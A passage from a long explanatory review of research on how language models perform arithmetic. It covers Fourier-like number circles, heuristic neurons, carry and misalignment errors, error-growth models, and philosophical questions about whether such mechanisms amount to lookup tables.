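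In terms of waves, the last-digit path corresponds to short periods and the approximate path to long ones. The feature for last digits 6 and 9, for example, is active on a grid of number pairs spaced ten apart in each direction. But the researchers labelled the features by hand and didn't test whether the model arranges them in circles, so the resemblance to Llama's mechanism is weaker than this description suggests.

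The researchers showed that the model uses these features for more than written sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that it would end at minute 45. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

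The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. On "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But when other features detect that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also activate a further stage that uses the 9 to reach 27. A rule that only favoured certain answers would be of little use here, because 9 is the wrong answer to the whole problem. The trace suggests that the model uses its addition rules more like a subroutine.

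These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the imitation network reproduces the original imperfectly. The swap from 1995 to 1998 is stronger evidence than the traces because the researchers made it in Claude itself.

### Rules that may read the circles

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ingredients among the actual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then scored each neuron by the chance that it contributes more to a random sum with a given property than to a random one without it. A score near 0 or 1 means the neuron tracks the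 property, and a score of 0.5 means it is uninformative.

For every last digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.93. A neuron in layer 21 scored 0.999 for sums that end in 1 and contributed almost nothing to other sums. As a check, the researchers repeated the search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron for division by 2 and one for division by 5, but for 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed close to chance. Many neurons tracked the tens digit, though less cleanly, and Arora and colleagues suspect these respond to the approximate size of the sum instead.

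The neurons seem to have other uses, as the features in Claude do. An automatic system that was not searching for arithmetic labelled one of the neurons for sums ending in 7 as responding to years such as 2017 or 1797.

This agrees with the traces in Claude on the main ingredients, size and last digit. It appears to conflict with the 28 neurons, which include several with period 5, whereas Arora and colleagues report just one. This may be partly because the two studies looked for different things. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that separate one class of sums from all the others, and a neuron that follows a wave does this badly because its activity is only slightly lower for the neighbouring remainders. The neurons they list for the last digit are also all in layer 19 or later, after the layer that writes the circles.

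That suggests a division by depth, in which layer 18 would represent the sum as waves and later neurons would combine the waves into sharp rules such as "ends in 1", as in the table of periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J similarly switches at layer 19 from building the helix for the sum to using it. Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described also come from late layers, such as 24 and 30. If this is right, the two accounts partly describe the same neurons in different terms and partly describe successive stages of one computation. This remains a conjecture, because none of these studies traced the connection from the circles to the later rules.

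### Where waves describe the rules badly

Rules about ranges take more waves to describe than rules about remainders. For the rule "between 150 and 180", applied to results from 0 to 309, five waves capture only about four fifths of the variation, and the rest is spread thinly over many more. Those five waves would have periods from 310 down to 62, which are not the periods that Feucht and colleagues found. Real neurons respond less abruptly at the edges of a range than this rule does, so they may need fewer waves, but describing them by approximate size is simpler and loses nothing.

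Other rules follow the way people write numbers. One early neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe responds to numbers near 17 or 170. These numbers begin with the same digits, and no single period connects them.

Residue rules remain useful for multiplication, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and waves can still express these rules. But the algorithm of adding angles no longer gives the answer. On the circle with period 10, 7 lies at 252° and 8 at 288°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where 5 lies, while 7 × 8 = 56 ends in 6. A network could still store numbers on circles and multiply them, but it would need an operation other than rotation.

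When division ignores the remainder, the last digits of the operands are a poor guide to the result. For example, 45 ÷ 4 and 47 ÷ 4 both give 11, while 55 ÷ 4 gives 13. This may be why Nikankin and colleagues needed a separate category for division neurons that favour a few unrelated results.

Even for addition, the case rests heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, because resetting the same kind of angles had little effect in Gemma 4 12B. Training on addition also doesn't always produce a periodic code. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on sums whose numbers each fit into one token, the representations that emerged depended on the optimizer. A network could presumably add with rules that never form circles, and the third position would be false for that network.

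### When several explanations fit

Asking which description is right assumes that only one is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit within it and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these circuits could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways.

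They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for them inside the network, and they found both. In each case, changing the network's internal states had exactly the effects expected from that algorithm. Researchers usually use interventions to rule out misleading correlations, but here the interventions could not distinguish between the two algorithms.

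The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. A language model is far larger and has far more to learn, so it is hard to say which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

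Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they posit different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, "active for even sums" and "a wave with period 2" are compatible, because they assign the same activity to the same neuron for every input. The choice between them depends on purpose. Rules are convenient for predicting which neurons a particular sum depends on, as Nikankin and colleagues did in their ablations, while angles are convenient for changing a 7 into a 6. This fits a pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues discuss, on which an explanation only needs to support prediction and control. Other disputes have answers that do conflict, such as whether the neurons work independently or in coordinated groups, and whether a model uses the Clock or the Pizza. A successful intervention may not be enough to settle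 these.

Two studies of language models disagree about how serious the problem is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 text-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one kind of word also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers conclude that the extraction method samples from a family of equivalent circuits. As a check, they applied it to small networks known to use two separate mechanisms, and it distinguished the two mechanisms.

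*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less comforting result from GPT-2 small, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale ran a standard circuit-finding tool with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and whether one circuit performed the task correctly on an example barely predicted whether another would. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour occurs mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it occurs in late ones. Even so, the circuits were more consistent with one another than random circuits of the same size.

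Neither study examined arithmetic, but both give reason to distrust any exact list of arithmetic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons for each operation, Feucht and colleagues kept 28 in a single layer, and other defensible cut-offs would have produced different lists. The broader finding is better supported, because patching, trained directions, an imitation network and estimated contributions all led researchers to neurons or features for the approximate size of a sum and for its remainder, usually its last digit. However, researchers applied three of these methods to closely related versions of Llama, so the agreement is stronger evidence about that family than about language models in general.

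## What long numbers, carries and errors show

Most of the evidence so far comes from sums small enough that a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or an algorithm could get them right. The three methods should fail in different ways on longer numbers.

There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a lookup table of whole sums would lack almost all of them. A bag of heuristics fails when the rules for the right answer contribute too little or other rules outweigh them, as may happen in Llama 3 8B, but its wrong answers should still share some properties with the right one. An algorithm never fails if it is executed correctly, but if each step has a small chance of error, it should fail more often on longer numbers, at a rate that depends on the number of steps.

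Some multiplication errors are consistent with heuristics. *Close enough?* (October 2026) examined products of two- to four-digit numbers in small Qwen3.5 models. The 2-billion-parameter model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, but in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit was correctly odd or even, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. A rule for odd and even results would produce this pattern if it worked while other rules failed, and so would a wave with period 2.

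### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2025. They gave each model 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew for every model that couldn't run code, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. So none of those models executes an addition algorithm reliably.

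Most of the mistakes are of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

The other kind involves a borderline carry. The model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 4,527 + 2,476 = 7,003, the hundreds column is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. A model that misses this carry writes 6 as the first digit instead of 7.

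Borderline carries and misalignment together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Borderline carries are the more common of the two for Claude, while misalignment is more common for the other models.

How a model misaligns numbers depends partly on how it splits them into tokens. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. It is more accurate when no digits are left over. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to use three-digit tokens too, and when it misaligns numbers, it most often shifts them by three places. The Gemini models appear to use single-digit tokens, and when they misalign numbers, they usually shift them by one place.

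A misaligned answer suggests that the model combines digits by position, as column addition does. Rules about the size of the result should have prevented it, because the shifted answer is several times too large. Errors on borderline carries are harder to reconcile with column addition. Someone adding a column has no more reason to forget the carry when the total is 10, as in 5 + 4 + 1, than when it is 13. But if a model only estimates whether the digits to the right produce a carry, it should be most likely to make errors when their sum is just above or below the threshold.

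Bie and colleagues suggest that a model has the same chance p of slipping at every borderline carry, regardless of the others. A sum with n borderline carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 19 add up to 9 or 10, so adding two random 20-digit numbers involves about 4 borderline carries, and adding two 75-digit numbers about 15. If p, the chance of getting a borderline carry wrong, were 2%, for illustration, the model would get 0.98⁴ = 92% of the shorter sums right and 0.98¹⁵ = 74% of the longer ones.

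To test the idea, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of these a model got right before its first slip. The counts largely matched the prediction, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to slip at the last borderline carry than at earlier ones, so the slips are only approximately independent. The formula also leaves out misalignment, which is the main problem for two of the three models above.

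### Steady slips or accumulating errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, published in January, propose a different formula. They assume that a model's attention is always slightly off target, and that these small errors build up over a long input until they push the model towards a wrong token. For an input of length c, the predicted accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

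Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with independent slips, using invented rates that make the two agree at 100 digits.

| Digits in each number | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
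| Independent slips | 91% | 80% | 63% | 40% |
| Accumulating errors | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% |

Independent slips do some damage at every length, whereas accumulating errors hardly matter at first and then cause a steep fall.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. It fitted most of the results well, and they report that a formula based on independent errors did not. This conflicts less with Bie and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because they checked independence only for borderline carries, in sums that all had the same number of such carries, while Raju and Netrapalli fitted overall accuracy across lengths.

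Their formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would make its errors erratic. So they prompted it to split each number into a list of digits, process the lists in a fixed way and write down every intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" in the prompt to discourage methods the model had already learned. With these instructions, its accuracy followed the formula.

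If they are right, a model may not use a single algorithm, even for one operation. The evidence is indirect, though, because the new prompt also changed how much the model wrote down. A good fit also doesn't confirm that faulty attention causes the errors. A version of the formula in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well, and Raju and Netrapalli preferred theirs partly because its values of q were easier to interpret.

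### A carry that is not quite 0 or 1

Unlike these two studies, a June 2026 study by Wen and colleagues looked inside the model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The results help explain why borderline carries are difficult.

A model that writes from left to right needs the carry into a column before it has written anything to the right of that column. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" Φ, which measures how much the columns on the right contribute:

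Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. For the first digit of 4,527 + 2,476, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003. The correct carry is its whole part, 1.

They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. From the model's mistakes, they estimate that this error is typically about 0.05. With an error of that size, the model would estimate a potential of 1.003 as less than 1, and so lose the carry, 48% of the time. At 1.1 this would happen about 2% of the time, and at 1.5 practically never. The model's actual error rate rose sharply near whole numbers and dropped between them, and the predicted curve accounted for 80% of the variation. When only two numbers are added, the borderline carries that Bie and colleagues counted are exactly those with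 a potential between 0.9 and 1.1.

In school arithmetic a carry is always 0 or 1. Wen and colleagues describe a continuous quantity, more like the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that the model would need an estimate for each digit it writes.

Probing results also suggest that the carry is the weak part. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column's own sum from the model's final state and another to read the carry potential, then used both readings to correct the model's digits. When they replaced the carry reading with the true carry, 96.0% of digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they replaced the column reading with the true column sum.

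They also tried to change the carry. Pushing the final state from the region for a carry of 1 towards the region for a carry of 2 changed the model's digit from 4 to 5, and states near the boundary needed a smaller push. But the two regions also corresponded to different answers, and in the last layer the model has little left to do except choose a token. The experiment therefore shows control over the answer more clearly than control over the carry. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit that does the arithmetic.

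### Swapping the carry

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, November 2026) applied a stricter test to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from intermediate stages of training. Probes could recover the carries from the model's internal state about equally well in an early version and in the finished model. It was harder to change a carry and get the answer that column addition predicts.

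For example, 2,347 + 1,225 = 3,572 has a carry from the units to the tens, while 2,343 + 1,225 = 3,568 does not. If the model keeps the carry as a separate item, transferring "no carry" from the second problem to the first should change only the tens digit, turning 3,572 into 3,562. Any other change counted as a failure.

Dalton tried this on 64 pairs of problems. Distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of the internal state to swap, produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the early version of the model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the finished one. Activation patching never produced it. Pushing the model along the directions the probes had found didn't control the carry either.

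These results weaken claims to have found a column-addition algorithm in a language model. To support such a claim, researchers should be able to change a carry and get the predicted change in the next digit. Dalton writes that no earlier study has managed this, and that most studies of arithmetic circuits leave out sums with carries. Baeumel and colleagues, for example, used sums without carries, so the model could get each digit right without any information passing between columns.

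The model may still have such an algorithm despite the failed swaps. It might store the carry in several places, or in a form these methods can't isolate. If it uses a graded estimate such as 1.003, as Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen, a clean swap between 0 and 1 may not correspond to anything inside it. The sample was also small, at 64 pairs in one model.

Another possible, more ordinary explanation is that the model reread the carry in its own text. In the patching experiment, the model was writing out its steps, and Dalton changed its state just before it worked out the target column. By then the carry could already have been in the text. Another of Dalton's experiments, which kept the finished model from looking back at certain statements, fits this explanation. Hiding the statement that used a carry disrupted that column's digit little more than hiding a random statement did. Hiding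 the preceding statement as well, where the model had worked out the carry, was more disruptive than hiding two random ones.

### One pass, written steps and calculators

A claim about how well a language model does arithmetic can refer to three different things:

- **Answering in one pass.** The model runs through its layers once and produces the answer as its next token.
- **Writing out the steps.** The model writes intermediate results, visibly or in hidden reasoning, and reads them again as it continues.
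- **Calling a calculator.** The model writes a request or a short program, and other software does the arithmetic.

A long answer without any working falls between the first two. The model makes a separate pass for each token and can read the digits it has already written, but it has nowhere to write down a carry.

The main findings about heuristics and Fourier features come from Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Feucht and colleagues, who all studied answers that fit in one token. The mechanisms they found may also matter when a model writes out its work, because a step such as "7 + 8 = 15" is a small sum that the model has to compute. But these mechanisms can't explain how the model keeps the columns in order or tracks a carry across a hundred digits.

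A network can fail at arithmetic without written steps even when it is large enough to succeed. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* (UChicago News) reports that after standard training, models with 2 to 12 layers correctly multiplied two four-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. They had not learned to keep earlier results for use in later digits. According to UChicago Computer Science, when the researchers trained a two-layer model to predict the running sums as well as the product, it reached 99% accuracy without writing out any steps.

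Written steps can help, but not always. Dalton compared Olmo's accuracy with and without written steps, using problems of two to six digits that it completed both ways. Asking for steps raised the finished model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points but made no significant difference to the two earlier versions. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared two settings of Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of basic number task. With about 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per problem instead of none, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer inputs but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. Without hidden reasoning, the model's visible replies were over four times as long and probably contained some working, so this isn't a clean comparison with one-pass answers.

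Newer models make far fewer mistakes when they can reason first. On October 31, 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several of them on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers. The models could use up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning, and had no calculator. The table shows how many problems the three strongest got right.

| Model | All problems (220) | 100-digit sums (20) | 300-digit sums (20) | 1,000-digit sums (20) |
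| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 20 | 18 | 9 |

All three models got every product right, and every sum of up to 100 digits, the longest that Bie and colleagues had tested. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors happened because it ran out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit, and their wrong answers had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A missed carry usually changes only one digit or a short run of digits, so at least some of these errors probably had another cause, such as losing track of a position.

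These results don't refute *AI-rithmetic*, which asked older models for just the answer. Some of those models can reason privately before they reply, and Bie and colleagues don't report how much they did, so it's hard to tell whether the results reflect one-pass or written arithmetic. Running code had a clearer effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with it, usually by writing a short program, but still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

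Mohsenvand also built a system that combines a small language model with a conventional program. For addition, the program gives the model one column at a time, with two digits and any carry, and the model answers in one pass. The carry can be blank or 1 and each digit can be blank or 0 to 9, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B with extra training, gets all of them right, so the system can add numbers of any length. In effect, the program runs the addition procedure and uses the model as a small lookup table. The system solved all 220 problems, whereas the same model without the extra training solved 23 when answering directly and 3 when reasoning first.

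The guarantee holds only if the model sees only the current column at each step. Mohsenvand proved that if a step can also read earlier steps, as it does when a model writes out its working, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length. A model could pass every test and still fail on a longer sum, because the text it has to read keeps growing.

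## Is either mechanism a lookup table?

Mohsenvand's system can add numbers of any length, yet the language model inside it only returns one of 242 memorized results. It would be odd to call the whole system a lookup table, and just as odd to deny that it contains one. Someone who calls a language model's arithmetic table-like could be making any of three claims:

- The model stores whole answers under whole questions, as Blockhead does.
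- The model contains smaller tables and combines what they return.
- The model computes a function that somebody could write out as a table.

The last claim is true of anything with finitely many inputs, including a pocket calculator, so it doesn't settle the question. In a 2023 post on how models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why networks fit this description so easily. If you list a neuron's activity for every possible input, the list is a lookup table. A layer's output is then a sum of lookup tables, whether the network has memorized random labels or learned something general. A neuron that detects vertical edges in pictures has such a list too, but "detects vertical edges" is a better description because it also covers pictures that aren't on the list.

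### From stored patterns to a looked-up answer

A more serious argument starts from how feed-forward layers are built. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that a neuron's input vector acts as a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector as the value stored under that key. They sampled 160 neurons from a small model trained on Wikipedia and showed people the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most. People found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text that ends partway through a range of times. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value boosted most was the next word of the neuron's best-matching text in up to 3.5% of cases, a low rate but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

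Nikankin and colleagues applied this reading to arithmetic. They expected keys to match numerical patterns and values to favour plausible answers, and for many neurons that is what they found. The argument that this makes the model table-like has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each heuristic neuron compares its input with a stored pattern.
2. When the pattern fits, the neuron writes a stored value.
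3. The model's answer is the sum of these values.
4. So the model looks up the answer.

The premises are roughly true. Premise 1 needs the most care, because a neuron can match partially, and it matches the output of earlier layers rather than the question itself. Premise 2 is true of indirect heuristics only if "value" includes information for later layers. Premise 3 leaves out neurons that affect the answer through other neurons.

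Even if we grant all three, the conclusion doesn't follow, because no single entry holds the answer. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 promotes every number in that range, and none of the rules pairs "226 - 68" with "158". Geva and colleagues found something similar in ordinary text. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any neuron in it. Many of the exceptions involved very common words such as "the", or very short texts, and they suggest that the model may store such cases in single neurons.

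But a network can also spread a lookup table over many neurons, which weakens this reply. The Google DeepMind team studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the search to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not work out how those neurons find the answer. They argue that this failure is unsurprising because knowing LeBron James's team tells you almost nothing about Donovan Mitchell's. A network that has memorized such facts therefore has no general features to use on the way to an answer, and its intermediate states are only mixtures of individual cases.

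A mechanism looks less like a lookup table if the parts of its sum have a meaning of their own, and in arithmetic many of them do. "The result is a multiple of 13" is a short description that covers many problems, and a neuron that follows this rule can help with a multiplication that was never in the training data. The team also describes an intermediate kind of task, which it calls memorization with rules of thumb. In English plurals, for example, adding "s" usually works, but a learner has to memorize "children" separately. Addition has no exceptions of this kind, so a model whose rules fitted together perfectly would not need to memorize any individual addition problems.

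### 10,000 entries or 641

Combining tables can also save a lot of storage. A single table for sums modulo 100, which keep only the last two digits, needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the remainders after division by 4 and by 25 together identify every number from 0 to 99. A table for sums modulo 4 has 16 entries and one for sums modulo 25 has 625, so the two tables need only 641 entries in total.

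For 47 + 85, the remainders modulo 4 are 3 and 1, which add up to 0. The remainders modulo 25 are 22 and 10, which add up to 32, or 7 after wrapping round. Only one number below 100 leaves 0 when divided by 4 and 7 when divided by 25, and that is 32, the last two digits of 132. (A system that also looked up the conversion into remainders and back would need another 200 entries, still far fewer than 10,000.)

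Column addition needs even fewer entries, 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, to cover every single-digit sum with and without a carry. The advantage grows as the numbers get larger, as the table shows for sums modulo 10,000, where the two smaller moduli are 16 and 625.

| | One table | Two tables of remainders | Column addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums modulo 100 | 10,000 | 641 | 200 |
| Sums modulo 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 390,881 | 200 |

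All three methods retrieve stored results, but they differ in how many sums each result applies to. In the single table, each entry answers one sum. The entry for 22 and 10 modulo 25 applies to 16 sums modulo 100, so a system that learned it from 22 + 10 could use it for 47 + 85 without having seen that sum. In column addition, the entry for 7 + 5 applies to sums of any length.

If containing a table were enough to make something a lookup table, column addition would be one, and so would every computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a tape of symbols and a finite table of rules for reading and changing them. Three rules are enough to add 1 to any binary number, starting from its last digit:

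- On a 1, write 0 and move left.
- On a 0, write 1 and stop.
- On a blank, write 1 and stop.

These rules turn 1011 into 1100, and they work just as well on a number with a million digits.

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block, who invented Blockhead, describes intelligent capacities as built up in this way from parts that are not intelligent. His example is a program that multiplies m by n by adding m to zero n times. The adding can rest on a circuit of two logic gates that handles just four cases, from 0 + 0 to 1 + 1. Block thinks that only a gate's inputs and outputs matter, so it makes no difference if the gate is a lookup table. For anything built out of gates, he thinks the method matters as well. He says that a multiplier that works in decimal and one that converts to binary and back are computationally different, even if they always give the same answers.

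Some language models seem to divide up sums much as the remainder tables do. *A Geometric Calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a model that splits 6 + 8 into small modular problems, one for each of several circles. On the circle with period 5, the problem is 1 + 3 = 4.

The model probably doesn't solve these small problems with exact tables, because the circle with period 100 alone would need 10,000 entries. A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has enough neurons to use one for each of the 10,000 sums that Feucht and colleagues tested, yet 28 neurons in layer 18 were nearly enough. This is good evidence against a table with one neuron per sum. The neuron count can't rule out a table spread over many neurons, but the regular periods of these 28 would be hard to explain if they stored unrelated answers.

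### The rotation circuit and its 113 numbers

The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network also begins with a lookup. The network retrieves a stored vector for each input number, which contains the number's coordinates on five circles. An idealized version would store 113 × 10 = 1,130 values for the inputs and another 1,130 for the candidate answers, while a table of every sum would need 12,769 entries. (The trained network is much less compact because it spreads the work over hundreds of neurons.) Between the two lookups, the network calculates the sum rather than retrieving it, just as a navigator who takes sines from a printed table still has to calculate the ship's position.

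The network cannot be a table of whole answers, because it gets thousands of sums right that were not in its training data. One might object that it is still effectively a table, because it handles only 113 numbers, 0 through 112. It has no vector for any larger number, and more memory would not help.

Block uses a similar point to distinguish Blockhead from a person. Blockhead can't continue once its stored conversations run out. A person also stops eventually, but could perhaps go on forever with unlimited memory and motivation, an idealized ability Block calls competence. Column addition meets the same standard, since it needs only more paper to handle longer numbers, but the rotation circuit does not.

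The objection shows that the circuit is less general than column addition, but not that it is a lookup table. Addition modulo 113 uses only 113 numbers, so the circuit covers the whole class of problems it was trained on, which is all the definition of an algorithm requires. A person who knew the formula for the circles could write down the vectors for a different modulus, whereas nobody can work out a missing entry of an arbitrary table from the other entries. The researchers know this formula, but the network contains only the results of applying it to 113 numbers and would need new training for a 114th. The heuristics in Llama 3 have a similar limit, because they only handle numbers that fit into one token.

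### Plus or quus

A finite mechanism also raises the question of whether anything about it makes the function it computes addition, rather than another function that has given the same results so far. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked this about people in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument and the main replies.

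Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic says that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits both functions. Having learned a general rule, such as counting the two groups together, doesn't settle which function they meant, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way. Kripke grants that the suggestion is crazy, but asks which fact about the person rules it out.

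Modular addition is a real function of this kind. It matches ordinary addition when the sum is below 113, but for 55 + 71 it gives 13 instead of 126. Someone who saw the small network add only numbers whose sums were below 113 could not tell which function it computes.

Looking inside a network can help when its answers fit more than one rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils equally well. Intervening on the ears could show which feature the network uses. Similarly, a mechanism that computes quus must treat numbers from 57 upwards differently from smaller ones, and a mechanism that doesn't will answer 125.

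Kripke rejects the idea that a person is like a machine built to add. Any physical machine has a limited range and can break down, and we can't say what counts as a breakdown until we know what the machine is supposed to compute. The encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's behaviour alone determines what Smith means by "plus", then 28 is the correct answer to a different question. Language models that miss borderline carries raise the same problem. We say they add badly, but their outputs also match some other function computed perfectly.

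One reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions, or what a person would answer if asked. But most numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so nobody is disposed to add them. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, where nobody will ever drop it. Paul Boghossian objects that it would still be the same glass there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Others hold that it is a basic fact that a person means addition by "plus", and that we can't reduce this fact to anything else.

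Kripke's own solution, on Wittgenstein's behalf, relies on the community. We say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough and the mistakes are not bizarre. By this standard, a model that misses a carry still counts as adding, but one that answers 5 to 68 + 57 does not.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) instead looks for an answer in symmetries, using functions on lists. Suppose we know that a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], and want to predict what it does to [2, 4, 3]. If removing the 4 before or after applying the function must give the same result, the output can't be [2, 4, 3], because removing the 4 from that leaves [2, 3] rather than [3, 2]. A similar requirement, that raising one number by 1 raises the sum by 1, rules out quus, because 56 quus 56 is 112 but 57 quus 56 is 5. A sceptic can still ask why this symmetry should hold for large numbers.

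None of these replies separates tables from algorithms, because the quus problem applies equally to a person doing column addition and to a network. It therefore can't be used to show that language models in particular lack the rule.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, draw a more practical conclusion, that success on a finite test can't establish that a model has learned a rule. They also see a difference between people and models in Kripke's solution. A community continues to correct its speakers, while a model under test faces only a fixed set of past judgments. (Developers do correct their models between versions, so this difference may be one of degree.)

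In experiments by Barman and colleagues, models trained on addition were nearly perfect at the lengths they had practised, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. The researchers argue that a system that had learned the rule should keep working or get worse gradually. Reliance on patterns tied to the training data would produce such a collapse, but so would accumulating errors of the kind Raju and Netrapalli describe.

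### Removing the weights that recite

If a language model stored arithmetic the way it stores memorized text, removing the weights it uses for recitation should damage both arithmetic and recitation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to this one on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data.

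Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss curves very sharply in some directions, because a small change there stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. But different passages depend on different directions. Averaged over about 20 million tokens of text, the loss looks almost flat in directions that only a few passages use, while it stays curved in directions that many texts share.

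The researchers estimated these averages for three of the model's later feed-forward layers. They kept the most curved components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and removed the flatter ones. The table shows how much of its original performance the model retained.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
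| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
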